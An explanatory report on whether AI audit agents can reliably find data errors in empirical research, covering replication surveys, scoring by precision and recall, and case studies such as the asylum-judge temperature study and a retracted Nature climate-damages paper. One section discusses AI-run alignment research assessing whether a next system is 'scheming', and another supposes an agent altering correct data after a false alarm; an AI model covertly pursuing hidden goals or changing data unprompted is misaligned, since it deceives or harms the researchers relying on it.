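# Can AI Research Assistants Reliably Catch Data Errors in Empirical Work?

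## Data errors, audits and how an auditor is scored

Empirical research draws conclusions from data such as survey answers, hospital records, court files and computer logs. Researchers usually write hundreds or thousands of lines of code to get from the raw data to a published result, and a mistake in the code or the data can change that result. A data error is a mistake in recording, converting, joining, selecting or coding data that makes the analysed numbers differ from what the researchers say they are. For example, a column labelled "kilograms" might contain some weights in pounds, or an analyst might match patients to the wrong hospital.

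Looking for such errors is slow, and researchers have recently tried giving the work to AI. An audit agent is a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) that can open files and run code, instructed to look for errors in a study. Its reliability matters for ordinary science and for automated alignment research, in which AI agents do most of the work of studying how to make AI systems behave as intended.

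### From a raw file to a published table

In a hypothetical study, a team wants to know whether babies born on hot days weigh less. One baby in its data was born in New York and weighed 3.4 kilograms.

Errors can enter when data are collected. A midwife whose scale shows 7.5 pounds might type 5.7, and nobody using the data later could tell. An analyst then cleans the file, removing impossible values and deciding how to handle blanks. Many datasets mark a missing value with a number such as 99, and an analyst who overlooks this will treat some babies as weighing 99 kilograms. Next, a script multiplies pounds by 0.4536 to get kilograms. If it also does this to data from a hospital that already used kilograms, a 3.4-kilogram baby is recorded as weighing 1.5 kilograms, which is small for a newborn but quite possible.

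The team now adds weather data by joining the table of births to a table of temperatures. The join uses a key, the column or columns that two tables share and that determine which rows belong together. Here the key is the hospital and the date. A merge error is a mistake in such a join that matches records wrongly, duplicates them or drops them. For example, if one table has "St Mary's" and the other has "St. Mary's", an ordinary join can drop the records of every baby born there.

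The team then selects its sample, perhaps full-term births from 2010 to 2019, and a reversed inequality sign is enough to keep the wrong babies. Finally, it runs a regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes on average as another changes. A mislabelled variable (hot days coded as cool ones) would reverse the result. The published table reports a single figure, in grams per degree, that depends partly on the midwife's 7.5.

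Three of these mistakes are worth working through in miniature, because they recur.

*Mixed units.* Three babies weigh 3.4, 3.1 and 3.4 kilograms, an average of 3.3. If the last weight is still in pounds, the column reads 3.4, 3.1 and 7.5, and the average rises to 4.7. Anyone who looked at the column would notice a 7.5-kilogram newborn, but they could miss the same error in a mother's weight of 150, which is plausible in either kilograms or pounds.

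*Time zones.* Suppose a baby is born in New York at 10:30 p.m. on 3 July, and the hospital's computer stores the time in GMT, as 02:30 on 4 July. An analyst who reads that as local time gets both the hour and the date wrong, and matches the birth to the next day's temperature. Any study that links events to weather runs this risk, including studies of whether heat affects asylum judges' decisions.

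Duplicated keys make a join repeat rows. Suppose three babies are born at one hospital on one day, and the weather table has two rows for that hospital and date instead of one, a morning reading of 24 degrees and an afternoon reading of 31. The join pairs every baby with both readings, so three rows become six. In general, *m* rows with the same key on one side and *n* on the other produce *m* × *n* rows. If the two weather rows were exact copies, the babies' average weight would not change, but the analysis would count each baby twice. If this happened to every baby in a large dataset, the usual standard error, which measures how far chance might have thrown the estimate off, would shrink by about 29 percent (to 1/√2 of its correct value), making the result look more certain than it is.

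### Why the program keeps running

These errors don't stop a program from running. A program halts when it cannot carry out an instruction, for example because a file or column is missing or someone has left out a bracket. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), which tested whether language models can repair broken research code, used failures of this kind, including outdated packages, syntax errors and missing variables. But a program can add 7.5 and 3.4 whatever their units, and it can join three rows with two. The unit and the time zone often appear only in the documentation or in somebody's memory. An analyst can write a check that stops the program if a join produces extra rows, but has to think of it beforehand.

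People miss these errors even when the documentation spells them out. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) ran an experiment on applicants for research jobs at the World Bank, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a master's degree. The applicants analysed data from an invented trial of a teaching programme. The data dictionary (the file that explains each column) listed 99 as the code for a missing test score. Anyone who left the 99s in got a statistically significant effect of around 0.15 standard deviations, positive or negative depending on the version of the data. With the 99s removed, the effect was about zero.

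The analysis covered candidates who had already shown they could run a regression. Among those whose wrong answer matched what earlier trials had led them to expect, 7.8 percent noticed the problem. When the wrong answer was a surprise, detection rose by about 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of almost 20 percent, with a p-value near 0.05. That difference is small and uncertain. The low baseline detection rate is harder to dismiss, though these candidates were taking a job test, and people who work with their own data for months have more chances to notice a problem.

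Sometimes the output is strange enough to prompt an analyst to check the data. In Storytelling with Data's *interesting data is probably wrong*, an analyst recalls charting the hours at which a public figure posted on Twitter. The chart showed no posts between noon and one o'clock, which looked like a discovery until the analyst found that those posts were marked AM instead of PM. The corrected chart showed a man of nearly seventy posting until four every morning. It was five hours off because the analyst had read UTC times (effectively GMT) as US Eastern time. The software gave no warning about either error.

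### Errors of other kinds

A study can be wrong without a data error. If the infant study compares rich districts with poor ones without adjusting for income, its method is bad, but its data are still accurately described. Fraud differs from a data error in intent. A file of invented records may look much like a careless one, and an auditor who sees only the file often can't tell which it is. Typing errors in the text, such as 0.21 in the article where the code gives 0.12, are worth fixing, but the analysis behind them may be sound.

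Data errors are not always clearly distinct from other errors. When an article describes one statistical model but the code runs another, readers are misled even though the data may be correct. Surveys of published work tend to count such cases together with data errors as "coding errors".

### Rerunning a study and auditing it

Many journals now ask authors to post a replication package containing the data, code and instructions that others need to rerun the study. A reproduction reruns the study and checks whether the published numbers come out again. This test is useful but limited, because it can succeed even when the numbers are wrong. If the script averages weights in pounds with weights in kilograms, rerunning it will produce the same wrong average. An auditor has to check instead whether the numbers mean what the authors say they mean.

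The best evidence on the gap between the two comes from a mass reproduction led by the Institute for Replication, a network that organises such checks. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 articles, 79 in economics and 31 in political science, published in 2022 and 2023 by 12 leading journals that all require authors to share data and code. Of the reproductions, 83 came from "replication games", one-day events at which small teams of researchers work on a recent paper in their own subfield. The other 27 came through the institute's board. Teams spent 13 working days on average, but this varied very widely.

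The teams were able to reproduce more than 85 percent of the published claims they checked. Yet they found coding errors in 26 of the 110 studies, not counting trivial problems like missing software packages and broken file paths. The rate was 26 percent in economics and 16 percent in political science, perhaps because economists' replication packages contain more code, which leaves more room for errors.

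| Where the error lay | Articles affected |
|---|---|
| Control variables | 10 |
| Sample or observations | 8 |
| Main independent variable | 5 |
| Dependent variable | 4 |
| Estimation | 2 |
| Inference | 2 |
| Other | 5 |

The 36 entries include some articles more than once. Errors in variables and samples, which are mostly data errors in the sense used here, account for 27 entries, and choices of statistical technique for only four. Not every error changed a conclusion. The serious ones included a very large number of duplicated observations and a treatment variable miscoded for many or all of the observations, meaning the study had mixed up who received the treatment. Another 13 studies had transcription errors, which were typically small.

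The "one in four" error rate can't be extended to fields where nobody posts data, because the sample was not random and leaned towards studies with public data in journals with strict sharing rules. Teams do not seem to have sought out weak papers, since only 3.6 percent chose theirs because they doubted the main results. Brodeur and colleagues think the true rate is probably higher, because their teams may have missed errors and many packages began with data that the original researchers had already cleaned. The article puts the share of packages with both raw data and cleaning code at about 30 percent in one place and 45 percent in another. On either figure, more than half the packages lacked raw data, cleaning code or both, so teams may have been unable to catch errors such as a weight left in pounds among kilograms.

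Nine of the 12 journals have someone run the code before publication and compare the output with the article, but these checkers "do not look for coding errors", as Brodeur and colleagues put it.

AI systems have become good at reproduction. Xu (2026), a political scientist at Stanford, applied an AI-assisted workflow to 384 studies and fully reproduced 237 of the 251 that had accessible replication packages (94.4 percent). *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, on 54 papers. Both correctly identified all ten papers whose data or code were insufficient for a rerun. When Codex failed on other papers, common causes were missing software packages and file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. However, a study with duplicated observations could pass all of these tests.

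### What an audit agent does

An agent works in a loop. The language model writes a command, such as "open this file" or "count the rows in this table", other software runs it, and the output goes back to the model, which writes the next command. In the study of babies, an audit agent could find in the documentation that two hospitals record weights in pounds. It could check the largest and smallest weights in the table of births, then trace the weight variable back through the scripts to see whether the conversion covered only those two hospitals. It could also count rows before and after the join with the weather data. At the end it would write a report listing the suspected errors and their locations.

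*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) studied 48 social-science papers whose replication packages averaged 5,599 lines of code. Few referees will read that much code line by line, which explains much of the appeal of using AI to audit it.

Projects differ in what they give the auditor. Kubota, Yakura and colleagues (2026) built a system that replicates the statistical analyses in social-science papers and also flags potential problems. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI agents produced the work under audit. Human reviewers received the code, the saved records of the agents' work and a final report into which the experimenters had inserted errors. They could also question audit agents about each of the three.

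### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Those are planted errors, which testers insert so that they know what an auditor should find. Natural errors are ones that the original researchers made unknowingly. These are the errors that matter in the end, but nobody has a complete list of them for any study. Some are found through forensic reanalysis, which works back from the published results, data and code to find where a study went wrong.

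Suppose testers plant ten errors in a set of otherwise sound studies, and the auditor reports twelve problems, six of them real.

| | Real error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| **Auditor reports it** | 6 found | 6 false alarms |
| **Auditor does not report it** | 4 missed | not countable |

Recall is the share of actual errors that the auditor finds, here 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, here 6 out of 12, or 50 percent. A false alarm is a reported error that isn't real. The last cell is empty because there is no sensible way to count all the places where an error could have occurred but didn't.

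Precision and recall trade off against each other. An auditor that flags every line of code has perfect recall but precision too low to be useful, while one that reports only the errors it can prove may have excellent precision but miss most of the others. Recall is even less reliable with natural errors, because testers can count only the errors somebody has already found. An auditor may even lose points for reporting a real error that no one knew about.

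Precision also depends on how common errors are, even if the auditor is equally good at telling faulty studies from sound ones. Suppose an auditor flags three quarters of the studies that contain an error and one tenth of those that don't. If 24 studies in 100 contain an error, close to the rate in the mass reproduction, it flags 18 of them and about 8 sound ones, so roughly seven flags in ten are right. If only 4 in 100 contain an error, it flags 3 of them and about 10 sound ones, so most of its flags are wrong.

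An audit report is clean if it identifies no serious errors. A reader cannot tell from a clean report alone whether the study is sound or the auditor missed a serious error. False reassurance is the confidence a reader takes from a clean report beyond what the report justifies.

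## Three answers to the question

The better the auditor, the more confidence a clean report justifies, but researchers disagree about how good AI auditors are. Two economists in Zurich expect AI to check research in bulk soon, with little human help. Several other groups would have AI check first and let an expert decide. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry particularly about AI safety research, where people may not discover that a check failed until after it has caused harm.

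### Checking everything by machine

Between January and April 2026, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers on the effects of taxes, laws and other policies. They did not know how good the papers were, because paying skilled people to review them all would have cost too much. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), they argue that if AI is going to produce research on this scale, AI will have to check it too.

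They believe that anything that can be verified should be. A typical paper might say that it used certain census data, ran a certain regression and found an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either true or false, and they define a reliable verifier as one that always detects and reports a false claim. Models have become much better and cheaper at this, judging by the pair's own benchmark, CRED, which is based on a catalogue of research errors. They conclude that automated verification of policy research "may soon be feasible at scale, reliably and cheaply".

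According to the same abstract, "Reliability, however, is not solved". AI verifiers find a smaller share of the errors when a paper contains more than one, and their confidence scores are too inaccurate for deciding which papers a human can safely skip. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also mention the "march of nines", a phrase the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy uses about self-driving cars. It means that going from 99 to 99.9 percent takes roughly as much work as getting to 99 percent. If auditing is similar, learning to catch the last few errors could take far longer than recent progress suggests.

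For their forecast to hold, the catalogue has to include the errors that matter. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott think it covers the most important ones, but not all, and they expect to revise it, much as doctors revise the International Classification of Diseases. The auditor also has to be able to work out the truth from the files it receives, and success on the benchmark has to carry over to papers without planted errors.

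### AI looks first, an expert decides

Abel Brodeur, who led the mass reproduction of 110 articles, also led an experiment that suggests a more modest role for AI. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta, Marcoci and colleagues compared researchers who worked without AI, with ChatGPT's help, or almost entirely through ChatGPT. They concluded that expert judgement "currently remains indispensable" for verifying empirical work.

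They would still use AI because checking by hand is expensive. They cite estimates of about $365 to reproduce one study from a leading economics journal and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data checks. An imperfect automated screen is better than nothing when nobody would otherwise check a paper. When a paper does get human review, they suggest, AI could handle routine debugging and preliminary checks while people concentrate on interpretation and the harder failures.

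The word "currently" matters because the experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and both are far weaker than the models of late 2026. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what AI can do and expect that newer models may close the gap.

Tests of newer models have led other researchers to a similar view. The economist Michael Wiebe (2026), in *Can AI do replications?*, tried them on a published paper in which he had already found ten problems. He judged them "useful as a first pass or an independent check", but noted that results varied between runs and that he had not tested for false alarms. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had AI agents reanalyse the data behind published claims. They also recommend AI for screening, not as a replacement for experts. One of their reasons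 would apply even to a flawless agent. Researchers can often analyse the same data in several defensible ways, so when a new analysis disagrees with the published number, someone has to judge whether there was a mistake or just a different defensible choice.

The backstop doesn't always have to be an expert. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) pairs a language model with programs that apply fixed rules, and argues that the model cannot replace running the code or computing over the data. In the study of babies, a short program could count the rows while the language model investigates why one hospital's babies are so small.

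This division of labour assumes that people do their part well. Most of the job applicants in Ferman and Finamor's experiment overlooked a missing-value code that the documentation explained. People may also search less carefully after a machine has searched. In Brodeur's experiment, teams with ChatGPT's help found fewer major errors than teams without it, which weakens the case for combining human and machine checks.

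### When nothing later exposes the mistake

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that uses AI agents to study whether its next, more capable system is safe. The agents' experiments feed into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new system is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone and humans have reviewed their work.

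In most fields, later events correct mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers can't count on this, because they might discover that an assessment was over-optimistic only after a company has released a dangerous system.

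The errors that survive review may also have common causes, since copies of one model share their training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three experiments each have a one in ten chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. But if the only possible error is a mislabelled data file that all three use, they will all be wrong one time in ten, and a reader who assumed independence would underestimate that risk a hundredfold.

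This argument is mainly about what Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear standards of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. They contrast these with crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, where experts can agree on whether the result is right. Many data errors are crisp in this sense, such as a script failing to convert pounds to kilograms. A very good audit agent could therefore remove many mistakes from alignment research without addressing the argument's main concern. The boundary isn't sharp, though. Bowkis and colleagues point out that apparently crisp work involves many small judgement calls, such as how to interpret a record of what a model did, and in an alignment experiment those calls often produce the data.

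### What would count as reliable

Some of the disagreement comes from setting AI different tasks and judging it by different standards.

| Who | What the AI has to do | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Find errors in policy research | Always reports an error if there is a true answer to check against |
| Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues | Rerun published studies, find coding errors, propose further tests | Does as well as human researchers |
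| Wiebe | Assess the methods and code of one paper | Finds the problems an expert found |
| Holtdirk and colleagues | Write a new analysis of a study's data | Recovers the published result about as often as human analysts do |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Help estimate whether the next AI system is safe | Gives a calibrated estimate the first time |

"Reliable" also has a narrower use. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* describes agents as starting to become "reliable executors" of established workflows, which means rerunning a study's code rather than finding the errors in it.

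"Always" is a demanding standard. If 1,000 papers contain one error each, an auditor with 99 percent recall misses ten. A journal editor who can't afford any audit would probably be delighted with that. But *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (2026), from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, calls for 99.9 to 99.999 percent accuracy when AI works unsupervised and the stakes are high. That is between one failure in a thousand and one in 100,000, and the paper expresses doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there.

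They also distinguish how often a system fails from how predictably it fails. If an auditor always misses duplicated rows, its users can learn to count the rows themselves, but they don't know where to look if it misses errors unpredictably.

An auditor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that about 90 in every 100 studies it calls "90 percent likely to be sound" are sound. An auditor that misses many errors can still be useful if it is well calibrated, because readers then know which studies need a closer look. They can't learn this from an auditor that finds nearly every error but expresses the same confidence about every paper. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott are closer to the advocates of expert review than their forecast might suggest, because they say that today's verifiers are poorly calibrated.

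### Where the answers part

Even with one task and one standard, people who hold these views would still disagree on at least five points.

One question is whether errors leave visible traces. Some leave none, as when the midwife typed 5.7 for 7.5. Others show up only when two files disagree, and Dong notes that comparing files cannot detect a figure that is wrong in all of them. If many serious errors leave no trace in the files, better models alone will not make automated checking reliable. Experts would do better only if they knew something missing from the files, such as which hospital still weighs babies in pounds.

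It is also unclear whether success on planted errors carries over to natural ones. Testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott say explicitly that their scores measure detection under their own classification. Natural errors may be odder or lie deeper in the cleaning code, and several may occur in the same paper. A large drop in recall on natural errors would seriously weaken the case for checking everything by machine, while hardly any drop would make it difficult to justify still having an expert look at every paper.

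False alarms matter because a screen saves work only if dealing with its warnings takes less time than checking the study directly. Dong argues that a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate, since an auditor can raise recall by accepting more false alarms. False alarms waste the time of any expert who reads the reports. If no expert is involved, an AI agent might act on a false alarm and change data that were correct.

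The groups also need different things from a clean report. If 1,000 papers are to be checked without reviewers, a clean report has to be good enough to replace a human reading. Brodeur and Wiebe need less from it because a person still examines the study in their scheme, although a busy editor may be tempted to rely on the report alone. Holtdirk and colleagues add that authors may learn to write papers that pass the automated screen without improving the analysis. Clean reports would then become more common and less informative.

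Bowkis and colleagues believe alignment research is a special case because it lacks a safe way to learn from failure, but they also say that error correction works less well in psychology than in physics. Policy research may not be much better off than alignment research, because a government can adopt a policy based on a faulty merge and never find out. The two fields could then differ mostly in how bad the consequences of errors are. Alignment researchers might even have an advantage with plain data errors, since their experiments run on computers and can record every step, whereas nobody can reweigh a baby born in 2012 to check the recorded birth weight. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, but they doubt that the methods for catching it will still work on systems more capable than the people checking them.

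## What traces data errors leave, and who can see them

Whether an auditor can find a data error depends partly on the traces it leaves. Published studies with known errors are the best guide to these traces, because the people who found the errors usually explained what made them suspicious and where they looked. A study of asylum judges is especially useful because it contained several data errors, including one that nobody could have corrected from the files its authors posted.

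### Hot days in immigration court

Heyes and Saberian (2019) reported in *Temperature and Decisions* that US immigration judges were less likely to grant asylum on warmer days. An extra 10°F reduced favourable decisions by 6.55 percent, or about 1.1 percentage points, even though the judges worked in air-conditioned buildings. They matched each of about 207,000 cases from January 2000 to August 2004 with that day's weather near the court.

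*Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (Roodman 2025) lists the many checks the finding had passed. When Heyes and Saberian substituted the weather from a day earlier or later, the effect nearly vanished, as it should if the day's own heat was responsible. The finding also held under eight changes to the fixed effects, which adjust for lasting differences between judges, cities and so on. But these checks all used the same data, including its errors. Weather from the wrong hours of the right day is still fairly good at predicting weather in the right hours, which may be why the results looked so reassuring.

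Holger Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, reran the posted code and got the published effect, so the study would have passed a reproduction. He then examined the data and the code that had assembled them (Spamann 2022, *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*). Alex Perrault had already alerted him to mistakes involving Philadelphia, San Antonio and San Diego.

Seven courts were matched with weather or pollution readings from faraway cities. The court in Arlington, Virginia, had readings from Arlington, Texas, about 1,000 miles away. The times were also wrong, because Heyes and Saberian averaged the weather from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m., but the weather records were in GMT. In New York, 6 a.m. to 4 p.m. GMT is 1 a.m. to 11 a.m. Eastern Standard Time, and in Los Angeles it is 10 p.m. the previous evening to 8 a.m. An asylum hearing that began at 2 p.m. was therefore matched with the temperature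 before dawn and during the morning.

The analysis also left out all 47,555 cases decided in 2001. It controlled for carbon monoxide, the data had no carbon monoxide readings for that year, and Heyes and Saberian dropped every case with a missing reading.

Finally, the data included cases that no judge had decided. Applicants had withdrawn about 20 percent of the applications and abandoned 7 percent, and the analysis treated these as denials.

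Spamann corrected the analysis in stages:

| Version of the analysis | Effect of 10°F (percentage points) | Standard error | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −1.07 | 0.27 | 206,924 |
| Right courts, local time, weather from within 20 miles | −0.67 | 0.27 | 202,963 |
| Pollution data from within 20 miles, cases without it kept, fixed weather stations | −0.48 | 0.24 | 248,587 |
| Same analysis, freshly downloaded data | −0.48 | 0.29 | 267,222 |
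| Judges' decisions to grant or deny only | −0.39 | 0.36 | 138,938 |

The largest drop, from −1.07 to −0.67, came from fixing place, time and distance together, so the table doesn't show how much the time zone alone mattered. The next drop depends partly on judgement. To keep cases without pollution readings, Spamann filled the blanks with zeroes and added a variable marking them as missing. Roodman points out that the article Spamann cites for this method advises against it, though he also found that leaving pollution out altogether hardly affected the dispute.

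If the weather doesn't influence who withdraws, counting withdrawals as denials should dilute any real effect on judges, as Roodman notes. The last step, which removed almost half the cases, should then have nearly doubled the estimate, from −0.48 to about −0.9, but the estimate shrank to −0.39. With a standard error of 0.36, this could easily be chance, but it shows the risk of guessing how an error affected a result without rerunning the analysis.

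### The cases nobody could pick out

An auditor with the posted files could have corrected the time zone, because Heyes and Saberian had included their raw weather data. But the posted data had no column distinguishing a judge's denial from an applicant's withdrawal, so the auditor could not have identified the withdrawn cases.

Spamann inferred the problem from official statistics, which showed that immigration judges decided only 149,164 asylum applications on the merits in fiscal years 2000 to 2004, far fewer than the 269,756 cases in the data. Heyes and Saberian confirmed privately that he was right. He needed the original case records to fix the error. The Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the immigration courts, has published them online since June 2018.

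The error left a faint trace in the article. It reported an effect of 1.075 percentage points, or 6.55 percent of the usual grant rate, which implies a grant rate of about 16 percent. Leaving out the cases that judges never decided would roughly double that rate. A reader who knew how often judges granted asylum could have found 16 percent suspiciously low, without being able to tell which cases caused the error.

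Heyes and Saberian also mistook a column of case completion dates for hearing dates. Spamann learned this from a reviewer of his comment. In 40 percent of the cases that judges decided on the merits, the completion date was later than the latest hearing, and sometimes the judge had chosen that later date. Hot weather might therefore affect when a judge finishes a case without affecting the outcome.

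When a case had a new hearing after it ended, the new hearing date overwrote the old one, so 10 percent of cases seemed to have had their hearing after they were over. Spamann could see that contradiction in the data and excluded those cases from his longer analysis.

Heyes and Saberian accepted several of the errors. In *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann* (2022), they used the right courts and local time and kept only decisions on the merits, yet described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". They could say this because they had also excluded Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the remaining cases. They argued that many of these applicants were fleeing forced sterilisation or abortion, and that judges decided such claims by different criteria. Without Chinese applicants, the effect was −0.97 (standard error 0.48). When Spamann put them back into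 the same corrected data, it was −0.37 (standard error 0.38).

Spamann saw no reason why heat would sway judges in other asylum cases but not in those of Chinese applicants. Roodman also found the exclusion hard to defend, because judges varied widely in how often they granted Chinese applicants asylum. One never did and another did 90 percent of the time, which suggests that the law left judges room for discretion.

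Correcting the errors produced a margin of error wide enough to include the original estimate, so it didn't prove that heat has no effect. Extending the data to 1990–2019 gave stronger evidence against the original estimate. Spamann's preferred estimate for that period was a *rise* of 0.30 points per 10°F, and the original effect lay well outside the margin of error. Heyes and Saberian accepted that their finding did not generalise to the longer period. Roodman sided with Spamann overall.

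Corrections can also go wrong. When Roodman reran Spamann's code, he got a secondary estimate of 0.32 from 487,431 cases, but the published estimate was 0.29 from 561,132. Spamann had a log showing the published figure but could no longer reproduce it and didn't know why. The journal's data editor had validated the files. The confusion over dates also continued after the dispute. The abstract of Heyes and Saberian's correction refers to the weather on the date of a case's completion, but the description in Saberian's *Data and Code for: Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"* (2022) refers to the date of adjudication. An auditor who compared the two would have good reason to ask what the column contains.

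### A cosine below zero

Finding the asylum errors took inside help and government records. A much simpler check would have exposed a mistake in *A test of corrections for extraneous signals in gridded surface temperature data* (McKitrick and Michaels, 2004). McKitrick and Michaels tested whether economic activity had distorted the world's temperature records, for instance because towns grew around weather stations. They ran regressions to see how far local climate and economic measures, such as income and coal use, explained the warming trends from 1979 to 2000 at 218 stations in 93 countries.

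One of the climate variables was the cosine of latitude, which is 1 at the equator and falls to 0 at the poles. The latitudes were in degrees, but the statistics program treated them as radians (180 degrees is about 3.14 radians). For a station at 60 degrees north, it therefore calculated the cosine of 60 radians.

| Latitude | Correct cosine | Cosine with degrees read as radians |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.15 |
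| 45° | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 60° | 0.50 | −0.95 |

The cosine of a latitude is never negative, so anyone who listed the smallest and largest values of the variable would have seen that something was wrong. Readers couldn't do this from the article alone, because its table of summary statistics gives the range of the latitudes, from −75.5 to 80 degrees, but not the range of their cosines. They would have had to open the data and computations on McKitrick's website.

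Tim Lambert, an Australian computer scientist, found the mistake by a different route. According to *McKitrick mucks it up* (John Q, 2004), a hostile blog post by the economist John Quiggin, Lambert noticed that McKitrick and Michaels had found almost no relationship between latitude and warming, although places at different latitudes are known to warm at different rates. He checked the data against the software and discovered the mismatch. Quiggin could hardly believe that such a gross error had gone unnoticed, so he looked up the software's documentation himself.

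Within a month McKitrick and Michaels had submitted a correction, crediting Lambert. In *Erratum* they reported that the latitude effect in their main analysis of gridded data had grown from −0.05 to −0.60, and that their overall conclusion was unaffected. Quiggin thought the economic variables had become much less important. The new tables partly support both views. Most of the economic effects were still statistically significant, but the effect of income had shrunk by 40 percent and that of economic growth by a third. Removing the economic effects had originally lowered the average warming trend from 0.27 to 0.11°C per decade, but after the correction it lowered the trend only to 0.18.

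Quiggin (2004), in *more shonky science*, blamed "asymmetric error-checking", in which researchers look hard for mistakes when they dislike a result and stop looking when they like it. He suspected that McKitrick had tried other versions of the latitude variable first, but he had no direct proof. Ferman and Finamor's experiment on job applicants weakly supports the general idea of asymmetric error-checking. If Quiggin is right, an auditor with no stake in the result has an advantage over the authors even if it knows less about the subject. McKitrick concluded that researchers should publish their data and code, and Quiggin agreed.

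### Dropping one country at a time

Lambert knew what the results should look like. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found a far more consequential error using a routine that doesn't require that knowledge.

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in *Nature* that world income in 2050 will be 19 percent lower than it would be without climate change. With high emissions, they estimated a loss of about 62 percent by 2100, roughly three times earlier estimates.

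Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang repeated the analysis, leaving out a different country each time. Leaving out Uzbekistan reduced the estimated loss from 62 to 23 percent in 2100 and from 19 to 6 percent in 2050. Leaving out any other country made little difference. The Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reports these results.

They looked closely at Uzbekistan's figures only after that. The data showed the country's GDP falling by almost 90 percent in 2000 and growing by over 90 percent in some of its regions in 2010. In World Bank figures for the past 40 years, its largest annual loss was 0.2 percent and its largest annual gain was 7.7 percent.

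A small example shows how one country can distort an estimate so much. Suppose three countries each grow by 3 percent, one in a year that is 1 degree cooler than usual, one in a normal year and one in a year that is 1 degree warmer, so temperature makes no difference to growth. Now add a fourth country, also 1 degree warmer than usual, whose GDP appears to shrink by 90 percent. The best-fitting line through the four points has growth falling by about 25 percentage points per degree. The line still falls by at least 23 points per degree if an analyst drops any one of the first three countries, but it is flat again if the analyst drops the fourth.

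The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the problem to a currency conversion. Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports, and somebody had converted them at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The figures from 2000 onwards came from the national statistics agency. The economy seemed to collapse in 2000, where the two series met. This doesn't explain the strange growth in 2010.

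In reviews that *Nature* has posted, a referee told the authors before publication, "I have a hard time in believing the results", because the damages looked too large. After some discussion, the referee approved the article anyway. A referee can doubt a result without knowing which country's exchange rate to check.

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz corrected the Uzbek data and also changed their method. They removed growth rates that spanned two data sources and added a term to control for economic trends unrelated to climate. Their new estimate for mid-century was 17 percent, close to the original 19. Hsiang objected that they had changed the setup to get the answer they wanted. The 6 percent estimate comes from deleting Uzbekistan, and the 17 percent estimate comes from both correcting its data and changing the model, so neither isolates the effect of the bad conversion.

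The article also had a problem that was not a data error. Schötz (2025) argued in *Matters Arising* that it understated the uncertainty, because regional economies rise and fall together and so provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated economies would. The revision widened the likely range for mid-century from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this still ignored strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone.

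On 3 December 2025 the three authors retracted the article. The Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says that *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction and that the authors would submit a new version. By then the US government and the World Bank had used the work in financial planning. According to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors had just updated its climate scenarios based on the article.

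### Three grades of visibility

These errors differ in what an auditor would have had to look at, and they fall into three grades.

Some data errors are visible in the files. A negative cosine of latitude is impossible, and a table of asylum cases by year would have shown none for 2001. Roodman also found that the asylum study's code groups cases by week and year, while the published table describes the groups as cities and weeks. An auditor has to look in the right place to find errors like these, but needs no special knowledge of asylum law or the climate.

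Other errors are visible only with outside knowledge. Matching a court in Arlington, Virginia, with a weather station in Arlington, Texas, doesn't produce an impossible record, so an auditor has to know, or think to check, that the two are in different states. Lambert was suspicious of the absence of a latitude effect because he knew what climate scientists had found.

This grade may suit language models rather well. Their training covers geography, the documentation of widely used datasets and the usual findings of many fields, which is more than most referees can bring to a paper. But a model that can answer "Where is the Arlington immigration court?" must also raise that question without being prompted when it checks a paper.

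The remaining errors, including the withdrawn asylum applications and the midwife's typing error, can be seen only by comparing the data with independent records. An audit agent with internet access could download the immigration agency's case records, but an agent with only the replication package could at best suspect a problem. For the midwife's error, there may be no other record to check.

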